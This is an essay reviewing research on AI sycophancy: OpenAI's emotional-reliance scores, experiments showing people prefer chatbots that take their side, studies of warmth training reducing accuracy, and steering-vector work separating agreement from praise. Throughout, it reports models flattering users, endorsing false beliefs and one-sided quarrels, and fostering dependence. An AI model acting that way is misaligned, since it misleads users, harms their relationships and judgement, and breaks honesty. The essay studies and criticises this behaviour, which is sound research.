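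Small differences near the top of the scale can matter more than they seem to, because a long conversation gives the model many chances to go wrong. The share of messages that broke the rules rose from 1.1% with the June update to 3.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each reply were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with 20 replies from the model would be about 20% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one. Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both figures too high.

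OpenAI regards the two models as comparable on emotional reliance because the difference was not statistically significant. The self-harm score did fall significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901, but OpenAI launched the model anyway because it saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly given good results from live trials more weight than the doubts of expert testers. But those trials measured what users liked, while the 2026 trials counted bad responses.

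The scores also don't track the changes in tone. GPT-5.5 Instant's score rose after the May update, which made it sound more natural in everyday conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was supposed to correct people more, got the lowest score in the table. Some of this may be chance, but the scores don't support the idea that a friendlier ChatGPT must make users more dependent. They are also another reason not to treat emotional reliance as a stand-in for sycophancy.

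### Voice

The clearest decline was in voice, where OpenAI tested GPT-Live against its predecessor, Advanced voice, on prompts taken from real use. The score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 for Advanced to 0.82 for GPT-Live, so the share of unacceptable answers rose from 12% to 18%. The smaller versions of both models scored 0.78. OpenAI had not simply neglected GPT-Live's safety, since it was much better than Advanced at refusing to help with illicit behaviour and better on self-harm.

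This result is more worrying because OpenAI built the test around cases that the existing voice models had handled badly. That should have put the old model at a disadvantage, yet the new one still did worse.

### Teenagers

OpenAI has set its strictest limits on companionship for teenagers. It trains its models not to take part in romantic roleplay with users under 18 or to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. On the under-18 test of emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below the GPT-5.5 versions, but the difference was again not significant.

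OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the under-18 tests, including emotional reliance. That improvement may not extend to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which most ChatGPT users have talked to since October, because they are separate models that OpenAI tests separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, also adds a test called MentalHealthBench, so the set of measurements changed again.

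An outside test published on the same day was much less favourable. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported on an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens in August as a version with stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17, but the institute called it an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said that OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect the chatbot to alert them if their child was in trouble, not to act like the child's friend, and to help with learning instead of just doing the homework. In the institute's tests, it behaved much like the earlier ChatGPT in all three respects.

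Both findings could be true. OpenAI scores individual models on hard cases it has selected, and a gain there may be too small for a tester to notice in the finished product, or may concern situations the tester never tried. The institute's assessment also cannot reflect the October update, which came out the day the assessment was published. The outside test is a better guide to what a teenager encounters, because it examined the whole product and OpenAI did not choose the questions. Torney complained that ChatGPT for Teens had barely changed, which is evidence that OpenAI failed to make the chatbot less like a friend, not that the chatbot had become more flattering.

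## Experiments on whether people prefer flattering models

Unlike the protests, experiments can separate a preference for warmth from a preference for agreement, because researchers control how each model behaves and randomly assign people to one. The results suggest that many people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, particularly in personal matters. There is less evidence that they want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give.

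A preference for flattery can be momentary, repeated or reflective. The user who failed a driving test might give the flattering reply a thumbs-up on reading it (momentary) and return to the same chatbot every evening that week (repeated). After failing the second test, they might wish it had told them there was no quota (reflective). A company can record a thumbs-up in seconds and a return visit within a day, but regret may take months to appear, and users have no button for reporting it.

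### Models that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. When users asked for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more often. The article could mean a relative increase, to about 58%, or an increase of 48 percentage points, to 87%.

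The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posters whom voters had condemned, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted that the park had provided no bins. The human approval rate was 0% only because of how the researchers chose the posts, so the gap between models and people would be smaller for ordinary quarrels.

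Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such support affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would have blamed them, and read one reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of support relative to criticism.

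| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Yet participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the supportive chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

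The first experiment also varied whether the replies sounded warm and human or like a machine. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how highly they rated the reply or whether they would return. The preference came from agreement rather than friendliness. The experiment tested something close to the question the Keep4o studies could not answer, but a single reply about an imaginary quarrel is a poor substitute for months of conversation with GPT-4o.

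The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore show that people prefer support to disapproval, which is less surprising than a preference for support over balance. They also measured willingness to return with a questionnaire and didn't check whether participants would have come back.

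### How much agreement people want

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with the user, one stayed impartial and one challenged them, and all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which version they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the one that agreed, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

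People who chose the version that took their side tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The preference was clear, but 45% chose a version that did not take their side. The trial was also short, with only three exchanges per version.

A company also needs to know whether it can gain by making an ordinary model more flattering. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4-mini without a system prompt to versions given different system prompts. They measured how often each version agreed with a user's stated opinion and how accurate its answers were after a user repeatedly challenged them.

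| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Told to be objective** | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| **No added instructions** | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| **Told to be strongly sycophantic** | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to improve emails of complaint. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the model without instructions. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the researchers could easily have missed a small advantage. The objective version may also have sounded brusque despite instructions to be respectful, so some participants may have been reacting to its tone.

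A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning in the ordinary version and 77% in a more sycophantic version.

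Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it for a later decision, in a choice that had real consequences for them, though that result was statistically weak. Perhaps they noticed that they were learning less. The ordinary chatbot, though biased, brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. With the extra sycophancy, this convergence almost disappeared.

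These findings are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current chatbots and then levels off or falls. A company would lose approval if its model agreed with users much less than competitors' models did, but gain little if it agreed more. This could help explain why ChatGPT's users ridiculed a more flattering model in April 2025 and then complained in August about a less flattering one. However, people hurt by a quarrel with a sister may want more agreement than people choosing investments, and many of the GPT-4o protesters had turned to it for comfort.

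Results from the wider market give some support to the idea of a plateau. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them favoured the user's side, but models released since 2024 showed no trend towards more sycophancy.

### Whether users notice

Flattery seems to lose much of its appeal when people recognise it. In Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars, participants also rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

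| | Moved toward the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary manner** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral manner** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

One participant who got both praise and agreement compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another participant's chatbot was instructed to agree with whatever he thought, and it did so in a neutral tone. He thought it agreed because he was "making good points".

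The effect was small: the combination of manner and agreement explained about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agreement in a neutral tone can seem sincere than that praise always backfires.

People can also lose trust in a model when they catch it endorsing something false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 participants, those who used a model that went along with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time. Their trust fell during the task, while trust rose among people using an ordinary model. People can't look up who was right in a quarrel, however, and many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the chatbot that supported them as "objective",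 "fair" or "honest".

If recognizing flattery weakens its appeal, a warning might protect people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust and made people less inclined to return, by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect.

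The warning banner did not make people feel less understood, less certain that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. They became slightly more suspicious of the adviser but still followed its judgment. A company has little commercial reason to add such a banner voluntarily, since it could reduce return visits, and a regulator who requires one shouldn't expect it to undo the advice's influence.

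### From ratings to training

If a company trains a chatbot on people's momentary preferences, those preferences affect every user. The classic evidence on these preferences comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 qualities, then examined which qualities predicted the answer that human raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped, though no single quality changed the odds of being chosen by much. When choosing between a persuasive answer that confirmed a user's mistake and one that corrected it, people and preference models usually but not always favoured the correction.

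Many people took this to mean that human raters make models sycophantic. Later studies have weakened that claim. The analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which included the same ratings, showed that raters often favoured agreement where it was appropriate. In the collection with annotators from five countries, answers that endorsed a user's unsupported beliefs about themselves did 7.7 percentage points worse than less agreeable ones. The choice of raters and their instructions therefore affect the results.

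The other challenge concerns when sycophancy arises during training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. In one model, SmolLM3, a measure of social sycophancy rose from 41% to 77% as the model learned to imitate example conversations, then fell to 74% during preference training, which came next. Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

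So developers can make a model sycophantic through the examples they choose, before anyone rates its answers. But whether preference training does harm can depend on how it is done. The models tested were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and none was trained with a reward based on clicks from users, like the one OpenAI added for ChatGPT in April 2025.

A company that trained only on people's immediate ratings of responses would have reason to build a model whose agreement seems earned. The model would avoid the extravagant praise that made HH, the April update, easy to mock, and it would not correct a false belief when the user was unlikely to discover the mistake. Users could find such a model harder to object to than HH even if it were no more honest.

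### Liking and wanting over several weeks

Ratings of a single reply also don't measure what happens as the novelty wears off. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and they could strengthen or weaken it. When they strengthened it a lot, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a relationship, and when they weakened it, the model was formal and distant. They did not directly set how often the model agreed with people, so the trial is about companionship more than sycophancy.

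In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and warmed to the distant ones. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

How much participants wanted their AI changed differently from how much they liked it. Those with relationship-seeking models felt six points sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also finished with a stronger desire for future AI companionship, even though they felt less understood than before. About 23% of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one more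 would follow this pattern. Four weeks of use did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

Sadness at parting isn't the same as addiction, and excitement fades in healthy friendships too. The results for behaviour were also less clear. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but they were not significantly more likely to do so with relationship-seeking models than with distant ones, so some people evidently grow attached to distant chatbots too.

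Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. If the same happens outside the experiment, a company that surveys its users before announcing a model's retirement will underestimate how upset they will be.

People liked a moderate level of relationship-seeking best and became most attached to it, while the highest level put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little below that moderate level. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend in sycophancy, so competition may be making chatbots more companionable without making them more agreeable. This conclusion is tentative because the two comparisons used different models and questions, and both relied on AI graders.

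Agreement may appeal to people for longer than companionship. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. The chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, so a shared history cannot explain the growth.

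By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their conversations with real people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people, how understood they felt by them, how humble they were, or their emotional well-being.

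Another three-week study, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), found even less of an effect. It compared how often people asked a sycophantic or a balanced chatbot to interpret their lives and relationships, and found no difference between the groups' trends over time. The increase in these requests was statistically significant only in the sycophantic group, but a result like that can easily arise by chance.

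A company that judged its models by return visits would probably build a moderately personal chatbot that mostly takes the user's side. Return visits would not show whether people came back because the last answer had helped or because they missed the chatbot. OpenAI's October 2025 target for daily users has the same limitation.

### What people endorse on reflection

In an international survey about AI by Coelho and Hale, which Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. In a separate survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who wanted advice on a personal situation considered validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them. But when other participants in the same research received validation from a sycophantic chatbot, most of those offered a choice picked it.

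Changing the question can change which answers people prefer. *LLMs as Oracles* describes a comparison between models' original answers and answers from versions the researchers had retrained. When people were asked which they preferred at that moment, they favoured the originals. When they were asked to take self-discovery into account, they no longer favoured the originals, but they did not choose the retrained versions significantly more than half the time.

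People may not always prefer the cooler or more critical model after reflection. Someone who has failed a test might decide, after careful thought, that they want sympathy that evening and can look at the marking sheet in the morning. The chatbot could respect that decision without inventing a quota to explain the failure.

What people think of advice on reflection is also hard to measure, because sycophantic advice can change the judgment they later use to evaluate it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who had received support were more convinced that they were right. If a company asked them a month later whether the advice had been good, many would presumably say yes, including some who had lost a friend by refusing to apologise.

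A better experiment would ask people again once they knew the outcome, and show them the reply they hadn't received. The driver who failed would see both warm replies after the second driving test and say which one they wished they had read. A company that trained on such answers would probably build a model that corrects people more often and scores somewhat worse in its first week. It would also have to wait months for each answer, while a competitor could retrain on thumbs-up clicks from the day before.

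## Whether a model can be warm without flattering

A company that wants its model to correct people more often might hope to soften the corrections with a warm tone. That works only if training the model to be warm does not make it less truthful. In the best-known experiment, such training did reduce truthfulness, but later studies suggest that the effect depends largely on how the developer adds the warmth.

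### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained GPT-4o and four open-weight models of various sizes. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies to sound warmer. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions, which were to leave every fact unchanged but express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. The researchers then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

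The original and warm versions then answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the article's abstract. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), most models dismiss as a hoax the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

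The gap between warm and original models changed when the user added something to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 7.4 points |
| **Admiration or deference toward the model** | 5.2 points |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 points |
| **A false belief** | 11 points |
| **A false belief and an emotion** | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness alone made no significant difference. The last row fits the failed driver, who is both upset and wrong. But about two-thirds of the gap for false beliefs remained when the user expressed no belief. The warm models had mainly become less accurate, and sycophancy accounted for only part of the decline.

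Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers then retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates were at most 3 points higher than the originals' and in some conditions 13 points lower. This suggests that the warm style, rather than the retraining, caused the warm models' extra errors.

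Finally, the researchers gave three of the original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, without retraining them. Accuracy fell again, but the drops were smaller and inconsistent. The largest drop, 14 points, came when users stated false beliefs.

The experiment shows that one common way of adding warmth has a drawback, but not that every way must, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their definition of warmth includes validating language, so they trained for more than a friendly tone. GPT-4o produced the training examples by rewriting existing ChatGPT replies. If ChatGPT had seldom contradicted anyone in those conversations, the models were trained on many examples of warm agreement and few of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

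### Whether the warmth caused the errors

Cold training is an imperfect comparison, because a direct and concise style could improve accuracy and so hide damage from the retraining itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Averaged over the three models, the shares of correct answers were:

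| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common misconceptions** | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| **General knowledge** | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| **Medicine** | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from unsuitable training material, since long chats have little in common with short factual questions.

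This objection is serious but not decisive. All three models had only about eight billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of much larger ones. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, so the training material had more opportunity to do harm. Unsuitable training material also cannot explain why accuracy fell when a model was merely told to be warm.

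Shi and colleagues found that effect too. When they gave GPT-4o mini the warmth instructions from the earlier study, its general-knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss and produced the best general-knowledge score of the eight prompts they tried. On a small Llama model, the warm instructions raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved the medical reasoning score. Shi and colleagues think the long prompt may have helped the model work through the mathematics, in which case warmth would not explain the gain.

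The studies also disagree about whether a user's emotions make models more sycophantic. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, and the models they tested became slightly less sycophantic. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models became more sycophantic when they were given information about the user's recent emotional state before responding to a post. An emotional remark attached to a factual question may affect a model's answer less than prior information about the user's mood affects its opinion.

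### Training warmth and honesty together

Shi and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. They put together 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests and gave each subject its own tone. Replies were direct in mathematics and law, professional in medicine, warm in emotional support, and firm where the user was inviting the model to agree. For comparison, they trained other copies to be warm about everything. One test measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief:

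| Model | Before training | Warm about everything | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| **Qwen** | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| **DeepSeek** | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, even though the training material now suited the tests. That does not fit well with the paper's title, although this part of the study had no neutral version for comparison. Matching the tone to the subject gave better results every time, but two of the models were still less honest than at the start.

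The study's sycophancy test is less informative because the models already sided with the user's opinion in more than 93% of cases before training, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic. Matching the tone reduced that rate to about 90% at best.

Matching the tone also had a drawback, since the copies that were warm about everything came out as the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons. The method assigns one tone to a whole subject, but many messages need two. The failed driver, for example, needs sympathy about the test and a firm answer about the quota in the same reply.

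*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) also supports the idea that the training examples matter. Cheung and Yang trained models on examples in which sceptical or confrontational users received warm, calming replies. The models stayed warm and complied with fewer harmful requests than models given ordinary warm training. The method might not work as well against flattery, however, because refusing a dangerous request is easier to recognise as correct than telling a friend that they are wrong.

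Among the large developers, Anthropic has acknowledged the problem most plainly. In December 2025 it had its models take over older conversations partway through, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. It attributed these results to a trade-off between warmth and reducing sycophancy. In 2026, after adding new training data on giving guidance, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships, and had also improved in other areas. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy substantially in the conversations where people most want support. The lower rate alone doesn't show whether users found Opus 4.7 as warm as Opus 4.6.

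### Agreement, praise and warmth inside a model

Researchers can also study this question by looking inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect the activations for many replies that contain praise and many that don't, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction associated with praise. Adding it to the activations while the model writes should produce more praise, and subtracting it should produce less. If this doesn't change how often the model agrees with users, the model can produce praise and agreement separately.

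Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method on arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models had been shown to answer correctly. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that repeats the 5 is agreeing sycophantically, and one that also calls the user brilliant is adding praise. Agreeing with a user who correctly says 6 is genuine agreement.

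In the early layers of the main model, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By the 25th layer, the similarity was 0.07. Praise had its own direction almost from the first layer. Intervening on sycophantic agreement in this model changed its rate by 17 percentage points on average, and changed the rates of genuine agreement and praise by about one point. The behaviours were harder to change separately in a small Llama model, where changing praise by 39 points shifted another behaviour by eight.

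So a developer may be able to remove false agreement and keep the true kind. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar result with a different test. At one setting, its intervention cut sycophantic agreement to 9% while the model still agreed with 72% of correct statements about hard facts. Stronger settings eventually made the output collapse. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) switched off a few attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that carried the user's stated opinion. The model became much less sycophantic and stayed nearly as accurate.

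The same intervention will not work in every model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared how models represent giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. The directions for the two were almost the same in Google's Gemma (similarity 0.84) but unrelated in Llama (−0.11). A developer who stopped Llama from agreeing with false claims might leave it just as ready to adopt a user's opinions.

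Efforts to make a model agree less can also leave its excessive praise in place. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise is for users' work. A model could reject every false claim in a business plan and still call the plan outstanding.

Unlike these studies, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested warmth. It used 1,000 prompts, each with replies that ranged from very cold to very warm but were meant to keep the same substance. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer.

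| Change to the model | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 85% | 61.5% |
| **More warmth** | 84.5% | 66% |
| **Less sycophancy** | 46% | 26.5% |
| **Both, by the usual method** | 51.5% | 30% |
| **Both, after separating the two directions** | 51.5% | 43% |

Adding warmth did not make the model more sycophantic, though its sycophancy rate was already 85%, which left little room for an increase. Reducing sycophancy eliminated more than half of the model's warm answers. The usual method recovered almost none of those answers, and mathematically separating the warmth and sycophancy directions recovered less than half.

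This may partly explain why GPT-5 seemed cold. OpenAI had trained it against sycophancy, and a model in which warmth and sycophancy overlap would lose warmth as a side effect. The evidence is thin, however, because Ogasawara and colleagues used a small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Their coldest examples were contemptuous, which is far from GPT-5's manner, and warm replies still tended to differ from cold ones in length.

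The link between warmth and sycophancy also varies between models and kinds of warmth. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open-weight models more or less agreeable characters to play. Agreeable characters were much more sycophantic in some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but other models showed no link or the reverse. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) separated how positive a model's emotional state is from how excited it is. Making a model more positive had inconsistent effects on sycophancy, while making it more excited reliably increased sycophancy. If that holds for ordinary chatbots, a calm and kind manner would be safer than an enthusiastic one, though it would disappoint some people who miss GPT-4o's enthusiasm.

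### Whether GPT-4o's successors lost their empathy

Many Keep4o campaigners said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every script five times, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

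| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empathy** | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| **Recognising a crisis** | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| **Avoiding unsafe advice** | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that the judge thought should come from a professional. These are averages, and the gap was large in some conversations. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

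Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misread a change in safety behaviour as a loss of empathy, but their study is too limited to establish this. Every model had a system prompt telling it to "be warm", so the results show how empathetic the models can be on request, which may differ from how they behaved in ChatGPT. The study also used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The scripted users never reacted to the models' replies, so no rapport could develop.

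The scores came from a commercial product made by the first author's company, and no clinician had yet checked them against human ratings. The definition of empathy included validation, so a flattering reply could have scored well. Nobody scored sycophancy separately, so the results would look the same if GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini comforted people equally but GPT-4o agreed with them more.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that the newer models felt colder because GPT-4o was less predictable, and people remember its best moments and forget the rest. But GPT-4o's average empathy score was close to the top of the scale, so much of the extra variation probably came from unusually poor replies. o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, yet people didn't come to love it, which Keeman and Keeman explain by saying that few people chatted with it.

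In a study they cite, people rated replies from GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor, as about 31% more empathetic than replies by humans, but an analysis of the wording found that the model relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. A simpler explanation may be that people partly judge empathy by such signs, so a model that drops them seems colder even if it understands the user equally well. Some users who asked for empathy may have been missing the flattery without knowing it.

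### Which requests a company could grant

A friendlier tone is the easiest request to grant. When instructed to be warm, GPT-5-mini matched GPT-4o on empathy, and OpenAI found no rise in sycophancy in its own tests after it made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025. The company still has to check each change, and ordinary benchmarks are not enough, because Ibrahim and colleagues found losses in accuracy that mostly did not show up on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The checks should include conversations in which a user is sad and also holds a false belief.

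A chatbot can also lecture less, as long as it still points out mistakes. It can write a resignation letter without remarking that quitting is a big decision, but it should mention that the contract requires two months' notice if the letter gives only one.

Continuity is harder to separate from flattery. A new model can keep a companion's name, shared history, favourite phrases and usual length of reply without agreeing more often. But people who accept only GPT-4o itself are also asking for its sycophancy, whether or not they want it. A developer could in principle reduce false agreement in the old model and change nothing else, but Ogasawara and colleagues' results suggest that the model might become colder, and its users would probably notice.

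Sympathy is near the limit of what a company can safely offer, because a sympathetic reply can also take the user's side. "I can see why that hurt" acknowledges a feeling, while "You have every right to be furious with her" judges a quarrel after the chatbot has heard only one side. Both sound kind, and an instruction to validate feelings could easily produce either, so a developer would need training examples that show the difference.

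Some users want a model to praise poor work, take their side in every quarrel, or confirm whatever they already believe, which it cannot do without more flattery. For them, a kind tone is a weak substitute, since agreement rather than warmth made participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more willing to return.
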